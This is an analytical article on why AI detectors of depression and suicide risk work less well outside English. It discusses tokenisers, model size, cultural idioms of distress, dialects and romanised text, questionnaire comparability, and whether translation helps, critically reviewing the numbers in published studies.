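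Developers can therefore reduce the penalty without waiting for more Bengali websites. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) presents four tokenisers that need 24% to 35% fewer tokens than GPT-4o's for Bengali. Three of them also need fewer for English. The ratio of Bengali tokens to English tokens falls by about 19% to 31%.

### What the extra tokens cost

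The most direct effect is a higher bill, since companies charge by the token. If Bengali posts take 4.5 times as many tokens as English ones, screening a thousand of them costs as much as screening 4,500 English posts. Computing time can rise faster than the bill, because these models compare each token with the others in the text, and 4.5 times as many tokens form about 20 times as many pairs.

Longer texts may also exceed a model's token limit. Roy, Roy and Patel calculate that GPT-4o's limit of 128,000 tokens holds only as much Bengali as 82,000 tokens would hold of English. That is still plenty for a single post but could matter for a detector that reads someone's whole posting history. The limit is a bigger concern with encoders, many of which accept only 512 tokens. An English post of 400 tokens fits, but at a ratio of 4.5 the Bengali version has 1,800 tokens, and the encoder receives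 little more than the first quarter. If the writer mentions a suicide plan in the last paragraph, the detector cannot find it.

The effect of splitting words on accuracy is harder to determine. A model can learn the meaning of a whole word such as "hopeless" directly, but fragments of a Bengali word appear in many unrelated words, and the model has to learn what each combination means from fewer examples. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Rust and colleagues in which multilingual models performed better in languages that their tokenisers handled well. But those languages usually have more training text too, so the correlation doesn't show how much harm the splitting does by itself.

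### How knowledge of English carries over

A detector would work much worse in Bengali if its model had to learn each language separately. A multilingual model uses the same parameters for every language and learns to give similar lists of numbers to words that appear in similar surroundings. Names, numerals, loanwords and pages that mix languages help connect the languages. As a result, "sad" and its Bengali equivalent can end up with similar numbers even if the training text included no dictionary.

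This lets developers fine-tune a detector on English posts and use it on Bengali ones. Suppose one of the numbers measures hopelessness, and the detector has learned from English posts to flag anything above 0.6. (Real models spread such a meaning over hundreds of numbers.) The English word "hopeless" scores 0.9. A common Bengali word for it, which appeared many thousands of times in the model's training text, scores 0.8, so the detector flags it even though it was fine-tuned only on English posts. A rarer Bengali word with the same meaning appeared only a few dozen times, and in fragments, so it scores 0.5 and the detector misses it.

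On this view, a detector trained on too little text does well on plain, common wording but misses slang, regional words and unusual spellings. A test made of clean, translated sentences would reveal few of these errors.

Bucur and colleagues found few systems that cover several languages at once, though they cite an early attempt by Coello-Guilarte and colleagues (2019) to use English resources to detect depression in Spanish posts. Translation tests provide better evidence of how training text affects how well a model handles a language. Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, then compared the results with the originals. Translation quality had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl, so this measure accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in quality.

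The logarithmic relationship implies that increasing a language's share of the web from 0.04% to 0.4% improves translation about as much as increasing it from 0.4% to 4%, so extra text helps the languages with the least text most. A language's share may also reflect other advantages, such as the attention that developers give to widely used languages.

### Why languages compete in small models

A drawback of sharing parameters across languages is that English training text adjusts the same parameters that the model needs for Bengali. A large model has room to keep patterns that are useful in only one language, but training a small one favours the patterns that reduce errors most often, and those are mostly English.

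A multilingual encoder can have little room in its vocabulary for each language. XLM-R has about 250,000 tokens for a hundred languages, an average of 2,500 per language, although related languages share some. The original English BERT has about 30,000 for English alone.

Chang and colleagues (2024), cited by Roy and Roy, tested how well models predict text in low-resource languages. Two multilingual models, XGLM (4.5 billion parameters) and BLOOM (7.1 billion), sometimes did worse than a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. A bigram model can learn from very little text, so a shortage of text alone does not explain the failure. But XGLM and BLOOM are old, and the result doesn't separate the effects of competition between languages from those of poor tokenisation.

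An encoder trained on one language avoids both problems. This may be why BERTimbau, built for Brazilian Portuguese, outperformed multilingual BERT in the test by de Oliveira and colleagues. BERTimbau-Base has the same number of layers as multilingual BERT, so depth does not explain the difference. Bucur and colleagues report a similar result for HeBERT, built for Hebrew.

Bucur and colleagues conclude that adapting a model to a particular language and culture often works better than general multilingual training. They may be right about culture, but a better vocabulary for the language and sharing parameters among fewer languages would produce the same result.

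*BanglishDepYT* suggests how much the choice of text matters. The researchers took SahajBERT, a Bengali encoder trained on Wikipedia and other web pages, and trained it further on YouTube comments. This raised its average F1 over ten training runs from 0.781 to 0.816, level with the multilingual MuRIL. IndicBERTv2, which covers 24 languages, did no better than the original SahajBERT.

The further training helped in eight of the ten runs, but every run used the same 150 test comments. When the researchers compared individual answers, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. If it holds up on a larger test, further training would improve a detector with fairly little effort, because unlabelled comments are much easier to collect than labelled ones.

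Bucur and colleagues point out that single-language encoders exist only for a limited number of languages, all with a fair amount of text. They are therefore unavailable where the shortage is worst, and someone building a detector for Yoruba or Sinhala may have to use a multilingual model despite its faults.

### Training in following instructions

An LLM trained only on web text continues whatever text it is given. To make it useful, developers train it further on example requests paired with good answers, and on examples of how to handle dangerous subjects. If most of these examples are in English, the model may understand a Thai post but still fail to detect depression or suicide risk in it.

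A language model can fail by not answering in the required format. When Burkert and colleagues gave instructions in the language under test and asked for answers in English, a program could read fewer of the answers. They wrote the instructions in English instead, which a detector's developer could also try.

Safety training can also cause errors, because a model that has learned to respond to suicidal messages with sympathy and a phone number might do so even when asked only for a label. The effect depends on how the surrounding software handles such a reply. Under the scoring rule that Skianis and colleagues used, a sympathetic reply to a severe post would have counted as "minimum" depression, so the detector would have missed the case. Bucur and colleagues also mention concerns that LLMs make up more information and give more unsafe answers in languages other than English.

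How much training a language gets after the web-text stage depends on more than its amount of web text. Burkert and colleagues put Arabic in their top group of languages because every major laboratory gives it dedicated training and testing after that stage. Thai has more than half of Arabic's share of web pages but lacks that investment and is in the second group. Anthropic (2026) says it spent six months collecting better training data in ten Indian languages, including Bengali, and that its models improved as a result. It gives no scores and acknowledges that AI models still do better in English.

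### How far the general gap has closed

Anthropic does publish scores for MMLU, a general exam of four-option multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to medicine. *Multilingual Support*, an older page, lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores as 90.1% in English, 77.4% in Bengali and 58.5% in Yoruba. *Multilingual support*, the current page, lists each model's score in each language as a percentage of its English score. The table converts the older results to the same form.

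| Language | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 96.9% | 94.6% | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| Arabic | 92.5% | 84.7% | 99.6% | 96.6% |
| Bengali | 85.9% | 72.9% | 99.2% | 95.4% |
| Swahili | 83.9% | 64.7% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Yoruba | 64.9% | 46.1% | 98.5% | 87.0% |

The strongest older model lost about a third of its English score when tested in Yoruba, while the strongest newer one lost less than a fiftieth. The older scores overstate how well those models handled Yoruba, because guessing earns 25%. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 37.6% in Yoruba, which is 12.6 points above guessing, compared with 56.5 points above guessing in English. By that measure, it kept only 22% of its English ability.

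The two pages use different tests. The older one used questions professionally translated into 14 languages, and the newer one uses Global-MMLU, which covers 42. The newer scores also exclude up to 1.7% of the questions because the models did not answer them or safety filters blocked them. Neither change seems likely to account for a gain of more than 30 points in Yoruba. A ratio near 100% can still hide a difference in error rates. If a model scored 93% in English and 98.5% of that in Yoruba, its Yoruba score would be 91.6%, and it would make about a fifth more mistakes in Yoruba than in English.

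Neither page has results for Thai or Russian. A harder exam, *MMLU-ProX* (2025), includes both, so a developer could use it to check a model. Translation has improved as well. Burkert and colleagues still find much worse results for languages with little text, but the gap has been shrinking with successive models.

### What exam scores leave out

High exam scores make it less likely that a model fails to understand ordinary Bengali words, which is a real advance, but they don't show that it can tell despair from exaggeration. An exam question is written in standard language, contains everything needed to answer it, and has one correct answer. None of this may be true of a post about wanting to disappear.

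Claude 3.5 Sonnet's exam scores in Spanish and Portuguese were nearly equal, at 87.3% and 86.5%. But when Raihan and colleagues tested it on tweets, it did much worse on the Spanish ones than on the Portuguese ones. Nobody could have predicted this gap from the exam scores, whether the language or the tweets caused it.

Models can also pass exams in a language without a firm command of it. Burkert and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, and the best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Linguists had chosen the sentences because they fooled other models, so the score understates everyday ability. The models mostly erred by accepting faulty sentences and seldom rejected correct ones. A detector that likewise accepted unfamiliar signs of distress as normal would miss people who are depressed or at risk of suicide.

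Detectors also have trouble with informal spelling. Anthropic advises users to submit text in a language's own script for the best results. Developers can do this in their prompts, but the posts a detector reads will still include Bengali typed in Latin letters.

Better general models also don't supply labelled posts. Turkish accounts for 1.35% of Common Crawl pages, about twice Arabic's share, but Bucur and colleagues found no depression data for it. Persian has slightly more pages than Arabic, but *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* argues that Persian lacks labelled data.

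Datasets of all kinds can be even more unequal than the web. According to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), Russian has 6.5% of Common Crawl pages but only 0.5% of the volume of datasets on Hugging Face. (Some Russian text is probably in the multilingual datasets, which the paper counts separately.)

No matter how good a model's Bengali becomes, researchers will still need labelled Bengali posts to test whether it distinguishes sadness from depression as Bangladeshi psychiatrists do.

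Services that can only afford a small model face a wider gap between English and other languages. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the four models on Anthropic's current page, scores 4.6% lower in Bengali than in English and 13% lower in Yoruba, while Fable 5.2 scores 0.8% and 1.5% lower. Anthropic also ran every model at its highest reasoning setting, which uses more tokens and costs more. A helpline that screens thousands of messages a day would probably choose a lower setting, and the published scores don't show how that would affect the gap.

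A cheaper model can also save less money than it appears to. For example, a model might charge a third as much per token as GPT-4o but have a tokeniser like Qwen2.5's. If the two models need the same number of tokens in English, the cheaper one would cost 33% as much for English posts. For Bengali posts it would cost 96% as much, because it needs 4.5 tokens for every 1.56 that GPT-4o needs.

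## Do speakers of different languages write about distress differently?

A model that reads Bengali as well as English could still miss depressed Bengali speakers if they describe their distress in ways that are rare in the mostly English labelled examples it learned from. Training it on more Bengali web text would not fix this by itself. Bucur and colleagues point out that most research on culture and depression online has studied people who write in English, so it is hard to say how common the problem is. Such studies can show that culture matters among people writing in the same language, but not how writing about depression differs between languages.

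### The word "I"

The best-known marker of depression in English is frequent use of the word "I". The usual explanation is that depressed people focus more on themselves. *A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use* (2017) combined results from 3,758 people and found a weak average correlation of 0.13, so depression accounts for less than 2% of the variation in how often people use the word.

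Even that weak link does not hold for all English speakers. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) recruited 868 Facebook users in the United States, half Black and half White, with the two groups similar in age and gender. Participants shared their status updates and filled in the PHQ-9 questionnaire. Use of "I" rose with the severity of depression among White participants but not among Black participants, even though Black participants used the word more overall and varied about as much in how often they used it.

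The researchers then trained one model on each group's posts and tested both models on both groups. The figures are correlations between predicted and actual PHQ-9 scores.

| Training posts | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| White users | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black users | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Adding text from a neglected group, the obvious remedy for a biased detector, did not work here. The second model's training data included writing by Black users, but it performed no better on them than the first model, whose training data did not. This suggests that the lack of such writing was not the only reason the first model failed on Black users.

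However, each model learned from only a few hundred people. Rai told Penn Today, the university's news site, that the patterns in Black users' posts might take more data to learn, or that stigma might keep signs of depression out of those posts. The PHQ-9 itself may also measure depression less well in one group, which would lower the correlation regardless of what people wrote.

Bucur and colleagues cite this study as evidence about "non-Western individuals", but everyone in it was American.

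### Languages that leave "I" out

Many languages let speakers drop the subject of a sentence, so a program that counts pronouns finds less to count. Here are ordinary ways of saying "I'm tired" without a pronoun:

| Language | Sentence | Word for word | What marks the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian | Sunt obosit | am tired | The verb |
| Turkish | Yorgunum | tired-am | The ending *-um* |
| Arabic | أشعر بالتعب (*ashʿur bi-t-taʿab*) | feel with-tiredness | The prefix *a-* |
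| Russian | Устал (*ustal*) | got-tired | Nothing; the ending shows only that the subject is masculine |
| Bengali | ক্লান্ত লাগছে (*klanto lagche*) | tired feels | Nothing |
| Thai | เหนื่อย (*nueai*) | tired | Nothing |
| Chinese | 好累 (*hǎo lèi*) | very tired | Nothing |

A program could recover the missing "I" from the grammar in the first three languages, but in the others it would have to infer from context who is tired.

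Language has a large effect on word counts. For *Detecting depression in speech using verbal behavior analysis*, Amorese, Cuciniello and colleagues (2025) recorded 241 people in Northern Ireland, Italy and Russia talking about their week. "I" made up 7.5% of the words in English, 3.8% in Italian and 3.5% in Russian. Across the three countries combined, depressed speakers used it more than the others (5.6% against 4.3%), but a cut-off learned from English would classify most Italians and Russians as healthy.

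In *Linguistic markers for major depressive disorder*, Trifu, Nemeș and colleagues (2024) compared Romanian interviews with 62 depressed patients and 43 healthy people, and found that "I" made up just over 5% of the words in both groups. They suggest that one reason is that Romanian speakers often leave out subject pronouns. But with only 105 people, the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in English.

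The Chinese results conflict. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis*, compared the posts of 789 users of Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, with their scores on a depression questionnaire. Use of "I" correlated with depression at first, but not after the researchers corrected for having tested 117 features. This is weaker evidence against the marker than it may seem, because a correlation had to reach about 0.125 to remain significant after the correction, and the English average of 0.13 would barely have done so. *Assessing Suicide Risk and Emotional Distress in Chinese Social Media* also found no link, and suggests that the Chinese "I" can include the speaker's community.

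Two other Weibo studies, *Linguistic Analysis for Identifying Depression and Subsequent Suicidal Ideation on Weibo* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) and *What Are the Characteristics of User Texts and Behaviors in Chinese Depression Posts?* (Liu and Shi, 2022), did find that depressed users say "I" more. Both compared depressed users from an online depression community with random users. People join such a community partly to tell their own story, which takes a lot of "I" whether or not depression itself increases its use.

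The fairest Chinese comparison is *Language Use in Chinese University Students With Depressive Symptoms* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), because all the students did the same task, recalling good and bad memories. Those with depressive symptoms used "I" more when recalling the bad ones. The link between depressive symptoms and "I" appears in some Chinese settings and not in others, so Bucur and colleagues go too far when they write that it has not been observed in Chinese speakers.

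Grammar can't explain every failure either. In *Affective language and transdiagnostic symptom burden in clinically referred adolescents* (Albayrak, Aslan Genç and colleagues, 2026), 445 young patients in Turkish psychiatric clinics completed 24 unfinished sentences. The count of self-reference included verb endings as well as pronouns, but it was still unrelated to symptom severity. A study of that size would probably have detected a correlation as small as 0.13. The task may explain the result, since openings such as "I wish I…" make everyone write about themselves.

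### English in seven countries

In *Diverse Perspectives, Divergent Models*, Ali, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how well detectors trained on the usual English datasets work for English speakers elsewhere. They tested the detectors on 267 Twitter users who had disclosed depression and 264 who had not, from seven countries where English is a first or official language. The researchers determined where users lived from their geotagged posts. They trained a word-counting classifier and an encoder called MentalLongformer on each of two older Twitter datasets, making four detectors.

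All four detectors found a larger share of depressed users in the United States, Britain and Australia than in South Africa, India, the Philippines and Nigeria. The detector with the highest recall found 90% in the first group and 48% in the second. The others found between 45% and 76% in the first group and 17% in the second.

Those figures leave out false alarms, which can be calculated from recall and F1. In the United States, the best detector found about 54 of the 64 depressed users and had an F1 of 0.64. F1 is twice the number of depressed users found, divided by the sum of all depressed users and all flagged users, so the detector must have flagged about 105 people, 51 of them wrongly. The last column below assumes that each country had as many comparison users as depressed ones, which is roughly true of the whole dataset.

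| Country | Depressed users | Recall | F1 | Other users wrongly flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 80% |
| United Kingdom | 45 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 70% |
| Australia | 31 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 75% |
| South Africa | 35 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 40% |
| India | 19 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 25% |
| Philippines | 58 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 15% |
| Nigeria | 15 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 15% |

The detector flagged nearly all the US users, so its high recall there is weak evidence of accuracy. By this estimate, it distinguished depressed users from others best in India, although Ali and colleagues write that all their models struggled there. Much of this detector's gap in recall between countries comes from how readily it flags users. A lower cut-off for Filipino and Nigerian users would close some of the gap but cause more false alarms.

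However, the two detectors trained on the other dataset mostly flagged fewer people, although the word-counting one flagged more in the Philippines. Both seem to have separated the groups somewhat better in the richer countries. The numbers for some countries are also tiny. For example, finding or missing one more Nigerian would change recall by 7 points.

The study may understate the problem because of how the researchers found users. They searched for phrases such as "I'm depressed", then read the results to remove jokes and exaggeration. This excluded Nigerians who never use such phrases, as Ali and colleagues acknowledge, so the detectors were tested on the Nigerians whose wording was closest to the American pattern.

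A 2019 study by Pendse and colleagues, cited by Bucur and colleagues, also found differences among English speakers. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada described their distress in more clinical language than users in India, Malaysia and the Philippines. A detector that relies on words like "diagnosed" or "anxiety" would therefore recognise distress more reliably in the first group, even if it handled English well.

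### Bodily complaints, set phrases and silence

An idiom of distress is a culturally shared way of expressing suffering. Bucur and colleagues give the example of *nervios* ("nerves"), used in Latin American communities for a mixture of emotional and bodily symptoms. People who report it often also have an anxiety or mood disorder. An English-trained detector that relies on the word's literal meaning might classify it as ordinary nervousness, such as before an exam.

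Everyday phrases can cause trouble too. The four below are ordinary expressions, not clinical categories.

| Language | Phrase | Literally | What it can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | মন খারাপ (*mon kharap*) | mind bad | Feeling low, for an hour or for months |
| Thai | เสียใจ (*sia chai*) | lost heart | Sadness or regret, but also condolences |
| Russian | душа болит (*dusha bolit*) | the soul hurts | Anguish, or worry about someone else |
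| Arabic | مخنوق (*makhnūq*) | strangled | Feeling stifled or fed up, or actual choking |

All four expressions almost certainly appear many times in the training data of a large current model, and the model can translate them. Judging how serious the distress is is harder, because the same speaker may use *mon kharap* about a cancelled picnic and about a depression that has lasted since spring.

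In some cultures, people play down emotional symptoms and report bodily ones such as pain or fatigue, which carry less stigma. Liu and Shi write that many Chinese patients go to hospital only once they feel physically unwell. Cultures differ in degree here, since bodily symptoms are part of depression everywhere. But a post about three weeks of headaches and exhaustion could equally describe a virus, and an annotator looking for sadness would probably label it "not depressed". A detector trained on such labels learns to ignore these posts.

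Religious language can mislead a detector in either direction. Ali and colleagues found that "god" was among the most common words in posts from Nigeria and India, whereas "work", "day" and "time" ranked high in the richer countries. A word-counting classifier trained on American posts has learned what "god" signals among Americans, which may not hold in Nigeria or India. The Chinese Suicide Dictionary, a word list that Pan and colleagues used to score suicidal thinking, includes 轮回 ("reincarnation") and 永别 ("part forever"), neither of which mentions death directly. In a literal English translation, "reincarnation" might look like a remark about religion, and in many posts it would be only that.

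Adding word lists of this kind seems to improve predictions of depression. When Lyu and colleagues predicted depression scores from a general Chinese word list, the correlation with the real scores was 0.26, and it rose to 0.33 when they added lists for suicide, morality and collectivism. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because a program picked the most useful features and the longer list gave it more opportunities to pick features that matched the scores by chance.

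Bucur and colleagues cite research suggesting that people in collectivist cultures disclose less about themselves online than people in individualist ones. In one study, however, Koreans disclosed less often than Americans but in more depth, so the difference isn't simply one of openness.

Bilingual people may disclose distress in one language and not the other. Tang and colleagues (2011), also cited in the survey, found that non-native English speakers use their first language for more intimate posts, and that those posts are more often negative. A company that screens only the English posts of a user in Dhaka could miss the more negative ones.

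### Dialect, mixed languages and Latin letters

A label such as "Arabic" covers several ways of writing. "I want" is *urīd* in the formal written language, *ʿāyiz* in Egypt (if the speaker is a man), *biddi* in Lebanon and *abgha* in much of the Gulf. A word-counting classifier trained on Egyptian tweets would not link *biddi* with *ʿāyiz*, so it could miss "I want to disappear" from a writer in Beirut. An encoder or LLM can link the two words if its general training text included enough of both dialects.

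Many people also mix languages within a message. Ali and colleagues give the example of a Filipino user whom their model misclassified. The user's text includes "i am worthless" and "feeling dead inside" in English, then switches to Tagalog with *gusto ko magbakasyon ng mahabang mahaba*, "I want to take a long, long holiday". The Tagalog is harmless on its own, but after the English it may be a wish to get away from everything, and a model has to read both languages to detect that. The researchers had tried to keep only English posts, but Twitter's language filter let mixed ones through. They did not measure how much the mixing lowered their scores.

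Spelling in Latin letters adds another difficulty because it has no fixed rules. People might also type *mon kharap* as "mon kharaap" or "mn khrp", and a word counter treats each spelling as a separate word, with far fewer examples of each. Arabic speakers often use digits for sounds that English lacks, so *taʿbān* ("tired") becomes "ta3ban". Many cleaning programs delete numbers before training, as Ali and colleagues did with their English data, and would change "ta3ban" to "taban".

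In *BanglishDepYT*, keeping romanised words and turning emoji into labels in Bengali comments raised a word-counting classifier's F1 by 0.15 but a Bengali encoder's by only 0.03. The encoder may have gained less because encoders split unfamiliar spellings into familiar pieces. The experiment changed the treatment of emoji and spelling together, so their separate effects are unknown.

### Does a questionnaire score mean the same thing everywhere?

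Questionnaires ask everyone the same questions, but translating them accurately is not enough to make scores comparable across languages. Two people who are equally depressed should also tend to give the same answers whichever version they fill in. Psychologists call this measurement invariance.

The PHQ-9 scores nine symptoms from 0 to 3, and researchers commonly count a total of 10 or more as depression. In an invented example, two patients are equally ill, and both score 2 for poor sleep, 2 for tiredness, 1 for appetite and 1 for concentration. The first also scores 2 each for low mood, loss of interest and feeling bad about herself, for a total of 12. The second finds it shameful to report low mood and considers self-criticism a virtue, so she scores 1, 1 and 0 on those questions and totals 8. She is therefore labelled healthy in the dataset, and a detector that recognized her depression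 from her posts would be counted as raising a false alarm.

Bucur and colleagues cite work describing self-criticism as a sign of healthy functioning in East Asian settings. They also cite evidence that adding local idioms of distress can make a questionnaire more accurate.

The Weibo data show that estimates of depression can depend heavily on the cut-off. By the standard cut-offs of the questionnaire that Lyu and colleagues used, 48% of their participants had at least mild depression and 21% had severe depression. The paper's estimate for China's population is 3.6%. Participants were young, posted a lot and answered for the past week only, so a higher figure is unsurprising. But some of them may have been stressed or lonely without being ill, and the researchers could not tell how many because they did no clinical interviews.

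Comparisons between countries are even less reliable when depression is labelled in different ways. In the study by Amorese and colleagues, the depressed speakers in Northern Ireland and Italy had a clinical diagnosis and were about 45 years old on average. The Russians were students of about 17 whose questionnaire scores passed a cut-off. Any difference between Russian and Italian in that study could be due to age.

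### What depressed people's writing has in common

There is a good case that these differences are smaller than they look. The diagnostic criteria for depression are used internationally, and the same signs keep turning up in unrelated languages. Words for negative emotions are more dependable than "I":

| Study | Language | More "I" with depression? | More negative words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amorese and colleagues | English, Italian and Russian, pooled | Yes | Yes |
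| Trifu and colleagues | Romanian | No | Yes |
| Albayrak and colleagues | Turkish | No | Yes |
| Pan and colleagues | Chinese | Yes | Yes |
| Liu and Shi | Chinese | Yes | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Chinese | For bad memories | Yes |
| Lyu and colleagues | Chinese | Not after correction | Only words for mental pain |

A Korean study of patients with bipolar disorder, *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression*, also fits the pattern. Depressed patients used more words for negative emotions, death and health, but how often they used "I" was unrelated to how severe their depression was.

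Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Pan and colleagues and Liu and Shi compared members of a depression community with random users, who were bound to write about happier things. Trifu and colleagues asked people to describe something they enjoyed, but sometimes asked patients for something they had enjoyed before their illness. That wording encourages talk of health and the past, and the patients talked more about both. The patients were also about 19 years older and had four years less schooling.

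The Turkish study by Albayrak and colleagues is more convincing because all its participants were patients answering the same prompts, rather than members of a support group compared with the general public. The use of negative words had correlations of 0.25 to 0.35 with depression and other difficulties, and the link with depression was about equally strong at all three clinics. These correlations are two to three times the English figure for "I", but they still leave most of the variation in symptoms unexplained.

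A model that understands a language well should therefore recognise plain statements of misery in it, and better general training probably helps with such posts. Distress is harder to detect in people who complain of headaches, ask for prayers or say nothing. Even plain statements are not equally informative for everyone. Rai and colleagues found 23 groups of negative words that tracked depression among their participants as a whole. For five of these groups, including words of worthlessness, self-criticism and despair, the link held only among White participants. Words that a developer would expect to indicate depression in any language therefore did not do so for everyone who wrote in English.

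## Can translated or synthetic text replace missing examples?

A developer who wants a Bengali detector but has few labelled Bengali posts may not have to collect thousands more. Software could translate each user's post into English and pass it to an English detector. It could instead translate labelled English posts into Bengali to train or test a Bengali detector. Or an LLM could write new Bengali examples for labels the developer chooses, such as an interview with a moderately depressed patient.

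Each method has a different weakness. Translating users' posts preserves what Bengali speakers chose to write about, including headaches and prayers, but every post has to be translated, and one bad translation can cause the detector to miss a person at risk. Someone can check translated examples for mistakes before the detector goes into use, but the examples still describe the distress of English speakers. Generated examples contain only what the LLM already associates with depression in Bengali.

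### Translating what the user wrote

The best result for translation comes from *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), which used notes from 200 psychiatric interviews in a South Korean hospital's emergency department. The patients had schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, depression or an anxiety disorder, with 50 in each group. A 7B open model translated the notes into English. It then listed five clues and the two most likely of the four diagnoses for each version, original and translated.

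| | Korean notes | English translations |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 118 of 200 | 149 of 200 |
| Correct diagnosis among the first two | 180 of 200 | 179 of 200 |
| First diagnosis was bipolar disorder | 119 of 200 | 45 of 200 |
| Clues that were not in the note | 30% | 13% |

The model made the translations itself, so its comprehension of Korean must have been fairly good. It had more trouble using the notes to make a diagnosis. Given Korean notes, it chose bipolar disorder for 119 patients when only 50 had it, but the correct diagnosis was among its first two answers as often as in English. Much of the gap between Korean and English may therefore come from a bias towards one label. Fine-tuning might correct that bias without translation, but Kim and colleagues did not try it.

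The translations contained about two errors per 250 words, including a "mother" who became a "grandmother", but none were judged likely to change a diagnosis. However, trainee psychiatrists had already put the patients' words into clinical terms and a standard style before the model translated the notes. A patient's own post would be harder to translate. Kim and colleagues give the example of *hwabyung*, a Korean term for suppressed anger that people feel as heat and tightness in the chest, which has no English equivalent.

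The Lebanese helpline calls that Ma and colleagues studied also gave better results in English. Results for written Arabic are mixed. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses*, Zahran, Fouda and colleagues (2025) translated five Arabic datasets into English with Google Translate and tested eight LLMs on both versions. They counted differences of less than 5% as ties. The LLMs did better on the original Arabic in 14 of the 40 comparisons and on the English translation in 12, with 14 ties. On average, balanced accuracy was 6.3 points higher in the original Arabic.

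That average is a poor guide because it comes almost entirely from the yes-or-no datasets, where the Arabic advantage was 17.3 points. Zahran and colleagues kept the instructions in Arabic even when the posts were in English, and two of the models, Jais and Mistral NeMo, had trouble giving usable answers to this mixture. Among posts for which both versions produced a usable answer, the advantage fell to 8.7 points. A developer who translates posts into English would normally write the instructions in English too, but the researchers did not test that combination.

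Two of the five Arabic datasets also contain text that was first written in English. One includes Reddit posts translated by Google, and the other includes English posts rewritten in Egyptian Arabic. Translating these posts into English partly returned them to their original language.

Which language worked better also depended on the model. Llama 3 70B and Phi-3.5 MoE did better with the English versions, GPT-4o mini did better with the Arabic, and Aya 32B did about equally well with both. A developer therefore can't assume that one model's result will hold for another.

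A rough calculation shows how much damage a translator can do before it stops being worth using. Suppose that a detector finds 88% of at-risk posts in English and 80% in Bengali. Suppose too that it misses every post whose warning sign disappears in translation and reads the rest as well as it reads English. If the translator loses the sign in 5% of posts, recall is 0.95 × 0.88 = 0.84, so translating helps. The break-even point is

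1 − (recall in Bengali ÷ recall in English) = 1 − (0.80 ÷ 0.88) = 0.09

Translation makes this detector worse if it obscures the signs of risk in more than 9% of at-risk posts. If a newer model finds 87% of at-risk posts in Bengali, that limit drops to about 1%. Translation is therefore most useful with small or old models, and it becomes less useful as the gap in model performance between languages closes.

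### The same loss on eight datasets

To measure translation damage directly, Raihan and colleagues used NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for about 200 languages, to translate each of their eight datasets into English and back. They then retested the seven LLMs on the back-translated posts.

Raihan and colleagues conclude that the loss in F1 varies with the language and its typology, or how it builds words and sentences. They write that the loss is small for Portuguese, Russian and Bengali and larger for Spanish and Arabic. They expect larger losses in "analytic" languages such as Thai, which use separate words where others use endings, and in "templatic" languages such as Arabic, which fit vowels around a root of consonants.

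The table shows the original scores minus the back-translated scores, both from chain-of-thought prompts. BLEU measures how many short runs of words the back-translated text shares with the original, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Dataset | BLEU | Loss for GPT-4o | Loss for Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, suicidal ideation | 69.9 | 0.94 − 0.87 = 0.07 | 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06 |
| Russian, depression | 51.2 | 0.87 − 0.80 = 0.07 | 0.85 − 0.79 = 0.06 |
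| Bengali, depression | 40.8 | 0.86 − 0.79 = 0.07 | 0.91 − 0.85 = 0.06 |
| Thai, depression | 32.2 | 0.85 − 0.78 = 0.07 | 0.80 − 0.74 = 0.06 |
| Arabic, depression | 16.2 | 0.95 − 0.88 = 0.07 | 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06 |
| Spanish, suicidal ideation | 6.3 | 0.84 − 0.77 = 0.07 | 0.79 − 0.73 = 0.06 |
| Thai, suicidal ideation | 1.1 | 0.91 − 0.84 = 0.07 | 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06 |
| Arabic, suicidal ideation | 0.5 | 0.89 − 0.82 = 0.07 | 0.91 − 0.85 = 0.06 |

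GPT-4o loses 0.07 on every dataset and Claude loses 0.06, whether almost none or most of the wording survived. Raihan and colleagues do not explain why the losses are so uniform. With the same prompts, Gemini 2 Flash loses 0.09 on seven of the eight datasets and 0.05 on the Bengali one. These figures do not support the claim about typology.

The paper's examples don't support the claim either. Raihan and colleagues cite GPT-4o's fall from 0.94 to 0.87 in Portuguese as a minimal decline, but its score fell by the same amount in Spanish. Their example of a gain, Claude in Bengali, relies on the original score of 0.84, which conflicts with the results table. They also note that Spanish has poor translations and low scores after translation, but these two models had their lowest scores in Spanish before translation too.

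Other prompts produced a few larger losses. Claude lost 0.16 on the Arabic suicide tweets with five examples in the prompt, but only 0.06 with either of the other prompts. The next largest loss among the three commercial models was Gemini's 0.15 in Russian with a zero-shot prompt, although Russian is supposedly one of the languages with small losses.

Even if the result of this experiment were reliable, a developer could not learn much from it about translating posts into English, because the LLMs were given text that had been translated twice instead of once. NLLB-200 may also have been a poor choice. Zahran and colleagues considered an NLLB model for translating English posts into Arabic and rejected it because its translations contained made-up content.

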